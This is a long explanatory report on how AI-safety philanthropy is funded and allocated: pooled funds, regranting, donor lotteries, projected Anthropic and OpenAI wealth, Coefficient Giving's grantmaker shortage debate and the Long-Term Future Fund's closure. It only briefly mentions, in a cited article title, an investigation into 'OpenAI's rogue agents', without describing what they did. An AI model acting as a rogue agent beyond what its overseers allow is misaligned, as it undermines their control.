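# Grantmaking reform in rationalist and AI-safety funding, and the case for large pooled regranting programmes

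## How AI-safety projects are funded, and why donors want to change it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing large-scale harm, through technical research, policy work and training people for both. Companies and governments fund some of it, but many independent research groups depend on donations. The donors come largely from two overlapping communities. Effective altruists try to work out where a gift does the most good, and the rationalist community grew up around online writing on reasoning and the risks of AI. For years, a few foundations and committees did most of the grantmaking, which means deciding which people and organisations get this money. In 2026, donors began to move larger sums through other arrangements, partly because they distrusted so much central control and partly because they expected more money than the existing grantmakers could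 handle.

### How a grant is made

A grant starts when a funder learns that a project exists, either through an application or through the funder's own search. Grantmakers call this supply of projects dealflow. The big funders mostly search. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest from a platform for public grant proposals, reports that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research. Coefficient, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in the field. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, does not answer most proposals, and the OpenAI Foundation has no application route for AI-safety work. A good project can therefore fail because no grantmaker has heard of the people behind it, and nobody will record the loss. Open calls can draw many more applications than they fund. The 2026 initiative grantmaking.ai, housed under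 Manifund, received 581 applications for $1 million and funded 33 of them. Some funders also practise active grantmaking, in which they identify a gap and look for a founder to fill it. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, is an attempt at this.

An investigator then reads the plan and budget and talks to the applicant, and perhaps to people who know the applicant's work. The investigator tries to judge whether the team can do the project, whether the project matters, whether it would happen without the grant (its counterfactual impact), and how much more money it could use well (its room for more funding). This takes time, and a hurried investigator will rely on reputation. Even a long process can miss things. On 3 October 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which combines several evaluators' judgements by algorithm, withdrew a recommendation three days after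 announcing it because it had since learned of public statements by the recipient. An earlier, faster grant to the same person had already gone out.

When a funder approves a grant, it sets the amount, the period and any conditions. A funder can back a bad project or turn down a good one, and only the first mistake is easy to see afterwards. It can also decide too slowly, which matters to an applicant with another job offer. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began granting at scale in 2026, says it takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, while Coefficient promises decisions within three months on its open calls.

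Grants must then pass legal checks. A charity must be able to show that its money serves a charitable purpose, and US law bars charities from backing candidates and limits their lobbying. Grants to individuals and companies usually need more paperwork than grants to registered charities. These requirements can determine what a funder is able to support. The outgoing managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, a part-time committee that closed in August 2026, cited institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and policy-adjacent work as part of their reason for closing.

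Approved grants still have to be paid. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to a count cited by Manifund. A funder can also shut down before it pays, as the FTX Future Fund did when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in 2022. After payment, the recipient should report back, and the funder should judge what the money achieved and decide whether to renew the grant. Without this follow-up, a funder cannot learn whether its judgement is any good, but funders easily neglect it because the next applications are already waiting. The Long-Term Future Fund's last narrative account of its grants covers the period to March 2024.

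### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

A donor who does not want to carry out all these steps has to delegate some of them. There are at least four ways to do so, and they differ in what the donor still controls.

In a pooled fund, many donors combine their money, and a central committee or head of fund decides where it goes. Donors choose only the fund. The Long-Term Future Fund worked this way. So does Shared Horizons, the Astralis Foundation's main vehicle, which has more than a dozen donors in several countries.

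In regranting, a donor, or a fund acting for the donor, gives each of several individuals a budget, and each regrantor can approve grants from it without a committee's agreement. This distinguishes regranting from pooled funding, but a pooled fund can also distribute money through regrantors, which is one reason people confuse the two. The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a version of regranting for its speculation grants, the fast grants it makes ahead of its main rounds. About 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000, for a combined budget of about $20 million.

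On a shared platform, donors see the same applications and evaluators' opinions, but each decides what to fund with their own money. Lightcone Commons, launched in July 2026, is the main new example. Platforms often host other arrangements too. Manifund lets donors pay projects directly or give a budget to a regrantor, and Lightcone Commons has invited some people to make immediate grants on their own authority. These categories therefore describe how a particular donation is allocated, and one organisation may fit several of them.

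A donor lottery reduces the time donors spend choosing where to give. Suppose ten people each want to give away $10,000, and choosing well takes forty hours of reading and calls. Working separately, they would spend four hundred hours on $100,000. In a lottery, they all pay into one pot, and a random draw picks one of them to choose where the whole $100,000 goes. A donor who puts c dollars into a pot of P dollars wins with probability c/P, so they can expect to direct (c/P) × P = c dollars, exactly what they put in. Each donor's expected research time falls from forty hours to four.

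The case for a donor lottery depends on the winner actually doing the forty hours of work. It also assumes that the hundred-thousandth dollar does about as much good as the ten-thousandth, which is plausible when the pot is small relative to the field's needs but less so when it is very large. Winning doesn't make anyone a better judge of alignment research. Someone who already gives millions gains little from a lottery, because a gift that size justifies the research anyway. Lotteries are probably a side issue for the sums now expected.

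### Who gives the money now

The figures below come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. They cover only AI-safety grantmaking and staff, as far as Manifund could separate these from the funders' other work. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Allocation to catastrophic risks generally |
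| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | Upper limit for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | 12 | Target in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | 10 | Main 2026 round only |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Its own forecast for its first round |
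| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 1 | Private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | about $0 | $11M | 1 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | 2 | €50M spread over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | 2 | Ten months of grants, extrapolated |
| Transformative AI Fund (successor to the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Money left when the old fund closed |

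The rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is much less reliable, because it consists mainly of targets and guesses. Its largest entry, $1 billion from Coefficient, is also the most doubtful. Coefficient's public lists showed about $287 million in relevant grants for 2026 by mid-October, though they omit some very large ones, including a $160 million grant announced in July. In TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, puts its total giving for 2026 at $2 billion, about half of it for global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends. The $1 billion entry is therefore plausible only if nearly everything else Coefficient funds counts as catastrophic risk, a category wider than AI.

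Some dollars may be counted twice. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund, and these made up $2.77 million of the $7.05 million Manifund moved in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the money left in the Long-Term Future Fund went into the first Lightcone Commons round, so it may be counted in both rows. Coefficient also supports BlueDot. Manifund thinks the overlaps hardly change the overall picture. That seems right for the totals, but the overlaps matter a good deal for the small funders. The staff column leaves out part-time evaluators, who do most of the judging at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, and Coefficient's 75 includes a share of its operations and communications staff.

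These numbers help explain why some donors are unhappy. Coefficient gave about 72% of the 2025 total, nearly all of it from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and backed the first round of Lightcone Commons, so the table has fewer independent funders than rows. Coefficient accepts part of the criticism. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes its appeal to other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". (Coefficient is the main funder of Transformer, a news site about AI.) The other worry is whether grantmakers have enough staff. Those in the table have about 140 in total, including people who never assess a grant, and the new money may be many times what they handle today.

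### The money that may come from Anthropic and OpenAI

The estimate that most people repeat comes from Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools:

- The OpenAI Foundation: 26% of a company then worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth: $900 billion × 13% × 80%, or about $90 billion.
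- Anthropic's employees, whose donated shares the company matches: about $60 billion, scaled up cautiously from an older estimate.

The total is $370 billion. If the owners want to spend 10% of it a year, that is $37 billion, compared with roughly $600 billion of annual charitable giving in the United States. If both companies double in value and the owners aim for 15%, the figure is closer to $100 billion. Ransohoff calls this napkin math and is estimating intended spending, not grants that anyone has agreed to make. Berger's later figure of $40 billion a year is, as TNW points out, essentially the same model restated, so it is not an independent estimate.

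The value of the founders' pledge depends heavily on Anthropic's share price. In March 2026 Transformer valued the pledge at $37.8 billion, using a company valuation of $380 billion and a stake of about 1.8% for each founder. In October, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate on stock worth $99 billion at the latest private price. In November, after Anthropic went public, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) put the pledge at $112 billion. The pledge's estimated value had tripled in eight months, although nobody had promised a larger share. The newest figure also implies that the founders own about 9% of the company, so Ransohoff's 13% now looks too high.

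Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering at $83 each. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes two funding channels besides the founders. One is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. The other is a programme in which about half the staff pledge shares. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer staff. With the stock at $95, the news site TechCrunch estimated the pledged shares at $23 billion and the match at $53 billion. Adding the Public Benefit Fund brings the total to $156 billion, excluding the founders. At the 23 November closing price of $87.64, the total was $144 billion.

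Very little of this is cash. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing holders sold 23.6 million of the 1,127 million shares in the offering, worth just under $2 billion; the rest of the proceeds went to the company. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the co-founders up to 365, though some of the co-founders' shares may be released at around 180 days. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock before spring 2027. Even then, the money may stay in a donor-advised fund, a charitable account whose owner takes the tax deduction immediately and chooses recipients later. These accounts have no annual payout requirement. In its filing, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

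The Public Benefit Fund has no timetable for giving, and AI safety may not be a large part of its purpose. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to specific populations and help for workers displaced by AI. It also rules out using the fund's Anthropic equity for lobbying or political giving.

The OpenAI Foundation's spending so far can be compared with the forecast. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It gave away about $41 million that year. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), relays a New York Times report that the foundation has approved $1 billion over the past eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.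 At that pace it approves a little under 1% of its assets a year, far below Ransohoff's 10%.

This is close to what past giving suggests. A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* observes that even the wealthy tended to give about 1% or 1.5% a year during earlier waves of new fortunes. The comparison is inexact because Ransohoff's rate applies to money that its owners have already set aside for charity, which tends to be given away faster. But 10% looks more like an aspiration than a forecast, at least for the next year or two. Kumar Garg, who runs Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

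Even low rates of giving would change AI safety. At the $83 offer price, the founders' and employees' pledges, with the company match, come to about $178 billion. Giving away 1% of that in a year would provide about $1.8 billion, roughly the total that the funders in the table expect to give in 2026. Some of it will go to other causes, since global health and animal welfare charities are preparing for the same donors. But at 5% a year, AI safety would need only a fifth of the money to receive the same $1.8 billion. The larger danger may be that all these pools depend on the value of two AI companies. A fall in AI stocks would shrink them all at once, even if the money were spread over more grantmakers.

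### From EA Funds to the platforms of 2026

In 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism started EA Funds, a group of pooled funds that included the Long-Term Future Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund followed in 2019 with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave individuals budgets to regrant on a large scale, but the programme ended when FTX collapsed that November. Manifund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund began in 2023. Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and set out to work with donors beyond Moskovitz and Tuna. The pace picked up in 2026, when Manifund opened the regrantor-led Falcon Fund in April and Lightcone Commons launched in July. In August EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head. In September the Survival and Flourishing Fund published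 the results of its first round with a second major funder, Moskovitz. By the start of November the donors on Lightcone Commons had apparently settled their first round, and a second was due to close in mid-December.

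## The case for more full-time grantmakers

The new platforms spread decisions among more people, most of them part-time. Coefficient Giving expects the same influx of money but wants more full-time staff to handle it. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, made the argument in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted in May under his forum name, lukeprog (2026). He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of this spending depended on a tiny number of people who could find projects, check them and recruit founders for new ones.

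Julian Hazell, who had just left Coefficient for the Astralis Foundation, estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide worked full-time investigating and recommending AI-safety grants. Hazell spent about twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. If the true figure is 50, the funders in the table above gave about $11 million per grantmaker in 2025 and expect to give about $37 million per grantmaker in 2026.

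### Applications, renewals and active grantmaking

Muehlhauser divides Coefficient's work into assessing applications, renewing grants to organisations it already supports, and creating new organisations.

A grantmaker can reshape a proposal as well as recommend or reject it. Hazell's examples include asking the applicant to budget more for one part of the plan and less for another, making the second half of the money depend on milestones, and suggesting a hire the applicant had not considered.

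The case for full-time staff is clearest for renewals. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, and its staff have seen the results of many of them. They also hear things in confidence that a part-time evaluator would not. A renewal can be quick, but Coefficient now uses renewals to push its best grantees to grow. Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, received a $36.6 million grant in November 2025, according to TNW. Less than a year later, Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it over the next two years.

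Creating an organisation is the active grantmaking mentioned earlier. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Muehlhauser wrote that the grantmaker must also persuade the chosen founder to take the money, and adjusts the plan to that person's strengths and views. He said that funders received no promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. The gaps he listed included tools for verifying international AI treaties, better systems for reporting AI incidents, and software that would let companies develop frontier models inside secure computing environments.

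This takes much more staff time per dollar than the other two kinds of work. An applicant arrives with an idea, a team and a budget, and an existing grantee also has a track record. In active grantmaking, the staff must supply the idea and find the team, and the search can fail at any point without moving any money. When it succeeds, the first grant is often small because the organisation barely exists. Suppose a $68 million renewal takes an investigator six weeks, while six months of looking for a founder ends in a $1 million planning grant. The renewal moves about $11 million per week of work, and the search moves about $40,000. (The timings are invented, but Coefficient makes grants of both sizes.)

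Coefficient has moved staff towards active grantmaking because its leaders now expect powerful AI sooner and still see gaps that nobody has applied to fill. It closed an open call for AI-governance proposals to free up staff time. Muehlhauser said he would rather have enough staff to do both.

### What another grantmaker would add

Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He also says Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned to, so when a strong candidate turns down an offer, it often ends up with one fewer grantmaker.

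Sophie Kim and Ady Mehta, who wrote about the coming Anthropic money in spring 2026, offer some evidence that more staff produce more grants. Coefficient's technical AI-safety team tripled in size in about a year, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. The team thought that impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If it had already found most of the good grants at $40 million, the next $100 million should have looked worse. This supports hiring, but only weakly, because the team was judging its own recent grants, and a greater willingness to spend might have caused both the hiring and the growth in grants.

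Favaloro, who made technical-safety grants at Coefficient, agreed that a shortage of staff had held back the team's grantmaking. But when the team tried to find out what it was missing, it was surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. If that is right, extra people reading the same applications might find little more to fund, and the case for hiring them depends more on active grantmaking.

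The $30 million figure is therefore an odd way to advertise the job. Muehlhauser expects most of his team's new capacity to go into strategy and active grantmaking, which move the fewest dollars per hour. A new hire might still reach $30 million by also handling a few large renewals. But the figure depends heavily on the size of Coefficient's grants, and someone who recommends one very large renewal has not necessarily done more good than someone who spends the year starting two small organisations.

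Muehlhauser says that without the extra hire, the money will usually "just sit in an account for another year". Taken literally, this means the hire gets $30 million to grantees a year earlier. The benefit is larger if next year's staff are just as busy, because the money would go unspent for even longer. A one-year delay is a serious loss to someone who expects transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) within three years, but it matters much less to someone who expects it in thirty.

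Besides more staff for Coefficient, Kim and Mehta want grantmakers with different views of the risks, some of them advising donors independently, so that the field depends less on Coefficient's judgement. They also worry that new donors who find no good advice will leave their money in donor-advised funds. Hazell adds that donors give more readily when they know somebody competent will look for projects. Both points are reasons to train people before the money arrives. In *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, Kim (2026) describes working on a BlueDot course in the fundamentals of grantmaking.

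The careers organisation 80,000 Hours also recommends the work. Its *Grantmaking for AI safety* argues that the field does not have enough grantmakers, and discloses that 80,000 Hours gets most of its funding from grants. Much of the case for more grantmakers comes from people who make grants or depend on them. They know the work best, but are unlikely to conclude that it matters less than they thought.

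### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind on 9 September 2026 to do active grantmaking on a larger scale. *Project Tailwind* presents the programme as a call for founders of ambitious AI-safety initiatives. Coefficient publishes a list of organisations it would like to exist, though founders can propose others. It also has talent scouts, pays a bounty for successful referrals, approaches people directly and holds pitch days with partner organisations.

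Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three levels of funding. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million give people 9 to 18 months to test an idea and find a team, and don't require a legal entity. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months. Coefficient will consider giving the largest projects $20 million to more than $200 million. A founder whose idea is going well can ask for the next stage of funding after three months.

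Coefficient invites promising people to submit a proposal, then holds a brief pitch meeting and aims to decide soon afterwards. Especially strong candidates can go straight to the meeting. Coefficient also urges would-be founders to talk to people already working on the problem, since the best outcome may be a new team inside an existing organisation.

With Tailwind, scouts and referrers do some of the headhunting involved in active grantmaking, and founders who bring their own ideas do some of the planning. But this also makes Tailwind partly an open call, which can bring in too many submissions. Coefficient automatically filters out submissions that have no direct connection to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems identify as AI-generated. It doesn't expect to answer everyone and may stop taking submissions if too many arrive.

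It is too early to judge Tailwind by its results, and the earlier record of active grantmaking is hard to check. Muehlhauser says Coefficient has created organisations this way several times, "to (I think) great success". Hazell says many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to describe. One public example that supporters cite is MATS, a training programme for AI-safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project with five fellows, and now trains around a hundred at a time. The grant was a good early bet, but it isn't much evidence for active grantmaking, because the people behind MATS had already thought of the programme.

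Two commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that active grantmaking works as well as he thinks. Buhl, who had done some incubator work, said it was usually better to found one organisation yourself than to get other people to found a couple, because a vision is hard to hand over and people talented enough to carry it out are often already doing something as good. Aaron Scher said the key question for anyone deciding whether to become a grantmaker was how well active grantmaking works, and he had not seen evidence to justify much confidence in it. He would put more effort into ordinary programmes for bringing people into the field. This seems to me the weakest point in Coefficient's case, because the need for more staff depends largely on the kind of work with the least public evidence behind it.

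### Scott Alexander's puzzle

Four days after Muehlhauser's post appeared, the blogger Scott Alexander asked in the comments why the money was so hard to place. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He hadn't thought the list through and meant it only to show that such organisations exist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him to evaluate applications for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander couldn't see how that fund could be doing good while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and these organisations still wanted money. He argued that if the fund's temporary evaluators choose well, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if the job is too hard for them, the fund may be doing harm and should stop.

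Julia Wise, another commenter, pointed out that Coefficient had funded almost all of the five, most of them within the past year, though perhaps not as generously as Alexander wanted. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several possible reasons why Coefficient hadn't given them more.

A good organisation can have a funding gap because it wants less of its income to come from Coefficient and money from other sources is scarcer. More Coefficient staff would not close this gap. The organisation needs a different donor, which is, if anything, an argument for the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

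Alternatively, the organisation might do some good with the extra money, but less than Coefficient requires of its grants. This also explains the gap without any shortage of grantmakers, but it is hard to reconcile with the complaint about idle money. Turning down a decent grant makes sense if the same money will soon fund a better one. If nobody has time to find the better grant, the money sits unused. Coefficient could reply that new staff will find it, but then the high bar makes sense only if its hiring plan succeeds.

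Two of Muehlhauser's reasons directly involve a shortage of staff time. An organisation may have become able to use more money since its last grant, but Coefficient cannot recheck every grantee every few months. Or its renewal may be waiting because nobody is free to review it. Both reasons answer Alexander's question, but these shortages also seem the easiest to fix. Coefficient already knows these groups and thinks well of them, so a short review, perhaps by a temporary evaluator, ought to be enough for many of them.

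Muehlhauser added that Alexander's information might be out of date, because news of a large grant can take time to spread. He guessed that Coefficient was happy to fund many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest grantees. In some cases he knew something that made him pessimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same choices. A commenter, Larks, suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of these explanations applied to each applicant. Part-time evaluators could then use some of what the full-time staff know, although confidentiality might make this difficult.

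His best answer is that the new staff would mostly do a different job. As far as he knew, the Survival and Flourishing Fund only responded to applications, whereas his team wanted people to develop strategy and start organisations. Temporary evaluators could be good at choosing among existing groups while Coefficient still lacked people to create new ones. I think this resolves Alexander's puzzle logically, but it doesn't explain why good existing groups should have to wait.

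Coefficient Giving's later commitments suggest that it didn't have to wait so long. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field. Coefficient expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

Much of the increase went to groups that Coefficient already supported. Besides the money for Redwood, its grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress. That is more than double what Epoch had received over the previous four years. People hired in the spring round can't have contributed much to the increase, since applications closed on 24 May. Bigger grants and faster decisions, which are roughly what Alexander had been asking for, probably explain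 more of it. Even so, Coefficient says it is still limited mainly by staff time.

### Twenty-eight workers per grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch, who leads Manifund's Falcon Fund, tested the shortage with some arithmetic in the same comment thread. He extended an earlier estimate of the field's growth to reach about 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety. Taking about 50 grantmakers from Hazell's range gives

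1,400 / 50 = 28 workers per grantmaker.

If the average organisation has ten staff, that is about three organisations per grantmaker. Abramovitch thought a grantmaker should be able to handle many more, especially when some grants are simple renewals. He had also counted people at AI companies and in government, who don't need grants. Excluding half the workers would lower the ratio of workers to grantmakers to 14, while counting only 30 grantmakers would raise it to 47.

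A Coefficient grantmaker commenting as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio measured the wrong thing. Grantmakers are also supposed to bring in people who don't yet work on AI safety, so the relevant number is how many people could work on it with funding. They also help grantees with strategy and important hires. Another commenter noted that short grants to individual researchers take a lot of grantmaker time per worker supported.

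The objection is right, and there is another problem with the ratio. It counts only the people who got money, so it leaves out the time spent reading unsuccessful applications. The grantmaking.ai round described earlier funded 33 of 581 applications, or about one in 18. This matters less for Coefficient, which finds many of its grants itself, but the ratio also leaves out failed searches for founders.

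Abramovitch was unconvinced. He said that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do something else. He added that if the ratio compared grantmakers with everyone who might work on AI safety, the second group could include nearly the whole human race. He also pointed out that having more money than good projects doesn't by itself show a need for more grantmakers, because it could mean that some existing grantmakers should leave and start projects.

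Scher made a similar argument. A funder with plenty of money and plenty of strong applicants can lower its bar and get through applications quickly. But he thought Coefficient had plenty of money and few strong applicants, in which case more people to assess applications won't help much. Either active grantmaking must produce new organisations, or some of the would-be grantmakers should found them directly. The choice depends on how much a talented person achieves in each role, which can't be determined from the number of workers or dollars per grantmaker.

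Funders also have options other than hiring full-time staff. A commenter called David T observed that other fields often bring in part-time outside reviewers when they need more capacity or expertise. Such reviewers would help with applications and renewals, but someone who works a few days a year is unlikely to recruit a founder and help set up an organisation.

### How good does a grantmaker have to be?

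Alexander also objected to Coefficient's job advertisements. He recalled Hazell saying that Coefficient needed relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of experience. If so, he argued, the advertisements should say that instead of encouraging applications from thousands of people who had no chance. He had stopped urging friends who seemed suitable to apply for this reason.

Muehlhauser and Hazell both denied that seniority was a general requirement. Muehlhauser named four people, including Hazell, whom his team hired during or soon after university and who moved a great deal of money within 18 months. A later commenter wrote that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Senior people are still scarcer, because junior staff need managers. Hazell has also said that funders are cautious about hiring because, while a manager can review a new researcher's work before it is published,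 checking a grantmaker's judgement takes time the manager may not have. He thinks Coefficient has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

Robi Rahman asked why Coefficient didn't just hire the runner-up when its first choice declined. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes does, but that too few candidates meet its standard and it will not hire anyone who falls short, partly because managers' time is scarce. Critics found this hard to reconcile with millions of dollars going unspent. Rahman said that if managers were the constraint, Coefficient should hire more of them. Others suspected that it liked having an exclusive staff.

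The argument got worse in June, when a commenter posted a rejection email from the same hiring round, which also covered biosecurity. Coefficient had received more than 1,500 applications, and it looked absurd to many applicants that Coefficient had extended the deadline in May because, Muehlhauser said, there were not enough.

Both statements can be true, since most of the 1,500 may have been unsuitable, and the number includes people who applied after the extension. But the number does show that Coefficient had plenty of applicants. It was short of people who met its standard and of managers to train them. According to the email, successful candidates stood out for their earlier involvement in AI safety or related fields, the quality of their grant ideas, and clear reasoning under uncertainty. A bright applicant from outside those fields would have had trouble showing the first of these.

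Whether the standard is too high depends on how much worse the next candidates would be. Coefficient could find out cheaply by letting more of them try. Peter Slattery suggested that it start people on very small grants, or on part-time work, and give larger budgets to those who did well. The test would be slow, because grants take time to show results, but Coefficient would learn more from it than from a hiring exercise. By 15 October, according to Manifund, Coefficient had no open roles and was taking only general expressions of interest.

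### Shorter investigations

Buhl asked why Coefficient didn't ease the shortage by investigating grants less instead of hiring more grantmakers, since its grantmakers spend a lot of time forming their own detailed views of each grant. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, the field was already investigating less than it had a year earlier, but he admitted that this didn't fully address the question.

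According to the September post, Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. He is setting up an institute to interest top mathematicians in AI safety.

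When money is plentiful and staff time is short, spending less time investigating each grant can be the right choice even if more grants go wrong. Suppose careful investigation produces ten grants a year, of which one is bad, while spending half as long on each produces twenty, of which three are bad. The faster method gives eight more good grants and two more bad ones. If bad grants merely waste money, the faster method is clearly better. If they do active harm, it is still better unless each bad grant does more than four times as much harm as a good one does good.

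Most training programmes and small research projects are probably safe to fund, but grants that could speed up AI development or damage the field's political standing may not be. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post cited Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI as a reason for care, because it looked terrible to him in hindsight. So it seems sensible for grantmakers to spend much less time on a familiar grantee's renewal than on an unusual project that might do damage, even when the renewal is far larger.

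## Part-time committees: the Long-Term Future Fund and its closure

Unlike Coefficient Giving, the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time managers and got much of its money from small donors. The managers spent most of their week running organisations or doing research, and judged applications in the time left over. According to EA Funds, the fund made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, worth just under $35 million in total. Coefficient gave Redwood Research more than that total in a single grant in November 2025.

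The Long-Term Future Fund started with one manager, Nick Beckstead, and by the end of 2017 donors were complaining that it paid out too rarely. A committee was running it by 2019. In December 2020, when the fund took questions from the public, it had five managers, all volunteers.

### How the committee decided

Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors in 2023 that it approved a grant if the average score was above a threshold, which depended on how much money the fund had. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and it rose to 2.9 in the summer of 2023 when donations were low. A proposal that three managers scored 4, 3 and 1 would average 2.67, so it would have passed in June 2023 and failed in August.

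Although the scores had decimal places, they were rough. Managers tried to judge whether a grant would clear the funding bar and took less care over applications that were obviously good or bad. In a 2023 discussion of its grants, the Long-Term Future Fund guessed that managers made explicit numerical estimates for 5% to 20% of grants.

The fund was also less of a committee than the voting rule implies. Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, wrote when she stepped down that only one manager by then looked at most applications, while she acted as a second pair of eyes (*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, 2023). She thought the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine".

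Under a working version of the conflict-of-interest policy, managers had to inform the chair if they lived with an applicant or had a romantic relationship, close friendship or close working relationship with one. By default they stayed out of the discussion and the vote, though colleagues could ask for their opinion. If nobody else was competent to judge the application, the fund could let the conflicted manager evaluate it after discussing the case. Managers did not have to publish their recusals.

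Most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were small. In its November 2020 round, the fund supported ten projects with between $3,579 and $100,000 each. The smallest grant paid for research into how long institutions survive, to help judge whether a charitable foundation could last for centuries. Lee Sharkey received $44,668 to spend the year before his PhD studying ways to monitor AI agents while they run. The average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600.

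The managers knew their process suited this scale. Oliver Habryka, one of the five, said in the 2020 question session that if a new organisation they had funded grew to a budget of $1 million a year, they could not evaluate its work well enough to justify covering all, or even half, of that budget. He wanted the fund to act more like an early-stage investor and leave established groups to other funders. Adam Gleave, another manager, was more hopeful that the fund could expand into larger grants, perhaps by splitting into two teams.

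### Would a working researcher choose better?

Caleb Parikh, the fund's last lead, made the case for part-time judges in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. He wrote that full-time grantmakers have little contact with the reality of building organisations or doing technical work. Without years of earlier experience, they rarely understand any area deeply, so they struggle to back promising ideas that other people overlook or think low-status. They also find it harder to change direction because of their past commitments to the community, whereas somebody who runs a research group has to notice when the field has changed.

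This is plausible, but the fund's write-ups show how much its experts relied on other people's judgment. The $100,000 grant in 2020 went to Vanessa Kosoy for a mathematical theory of AI alignment. Habryka was more excited about it than any other grant in the round, but said he had not managed to fully understand her research agenda. He relied mainly on references from researchers at two institutes and a few independent researchers. A full-time grantmaker could have asked for the same references. Habryka may have known better whom to ask and how much weight to give the answers. However, nobody seems to have tested whether part-time judges pick better grants.

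The fund also heard about projects that others missed, because it took applications for almost anything at any time. Bergal thought this had led to some good grants, and that seeing the applications helped her in her other job at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). But a fund doesn't need part-time staff to take applications this way.

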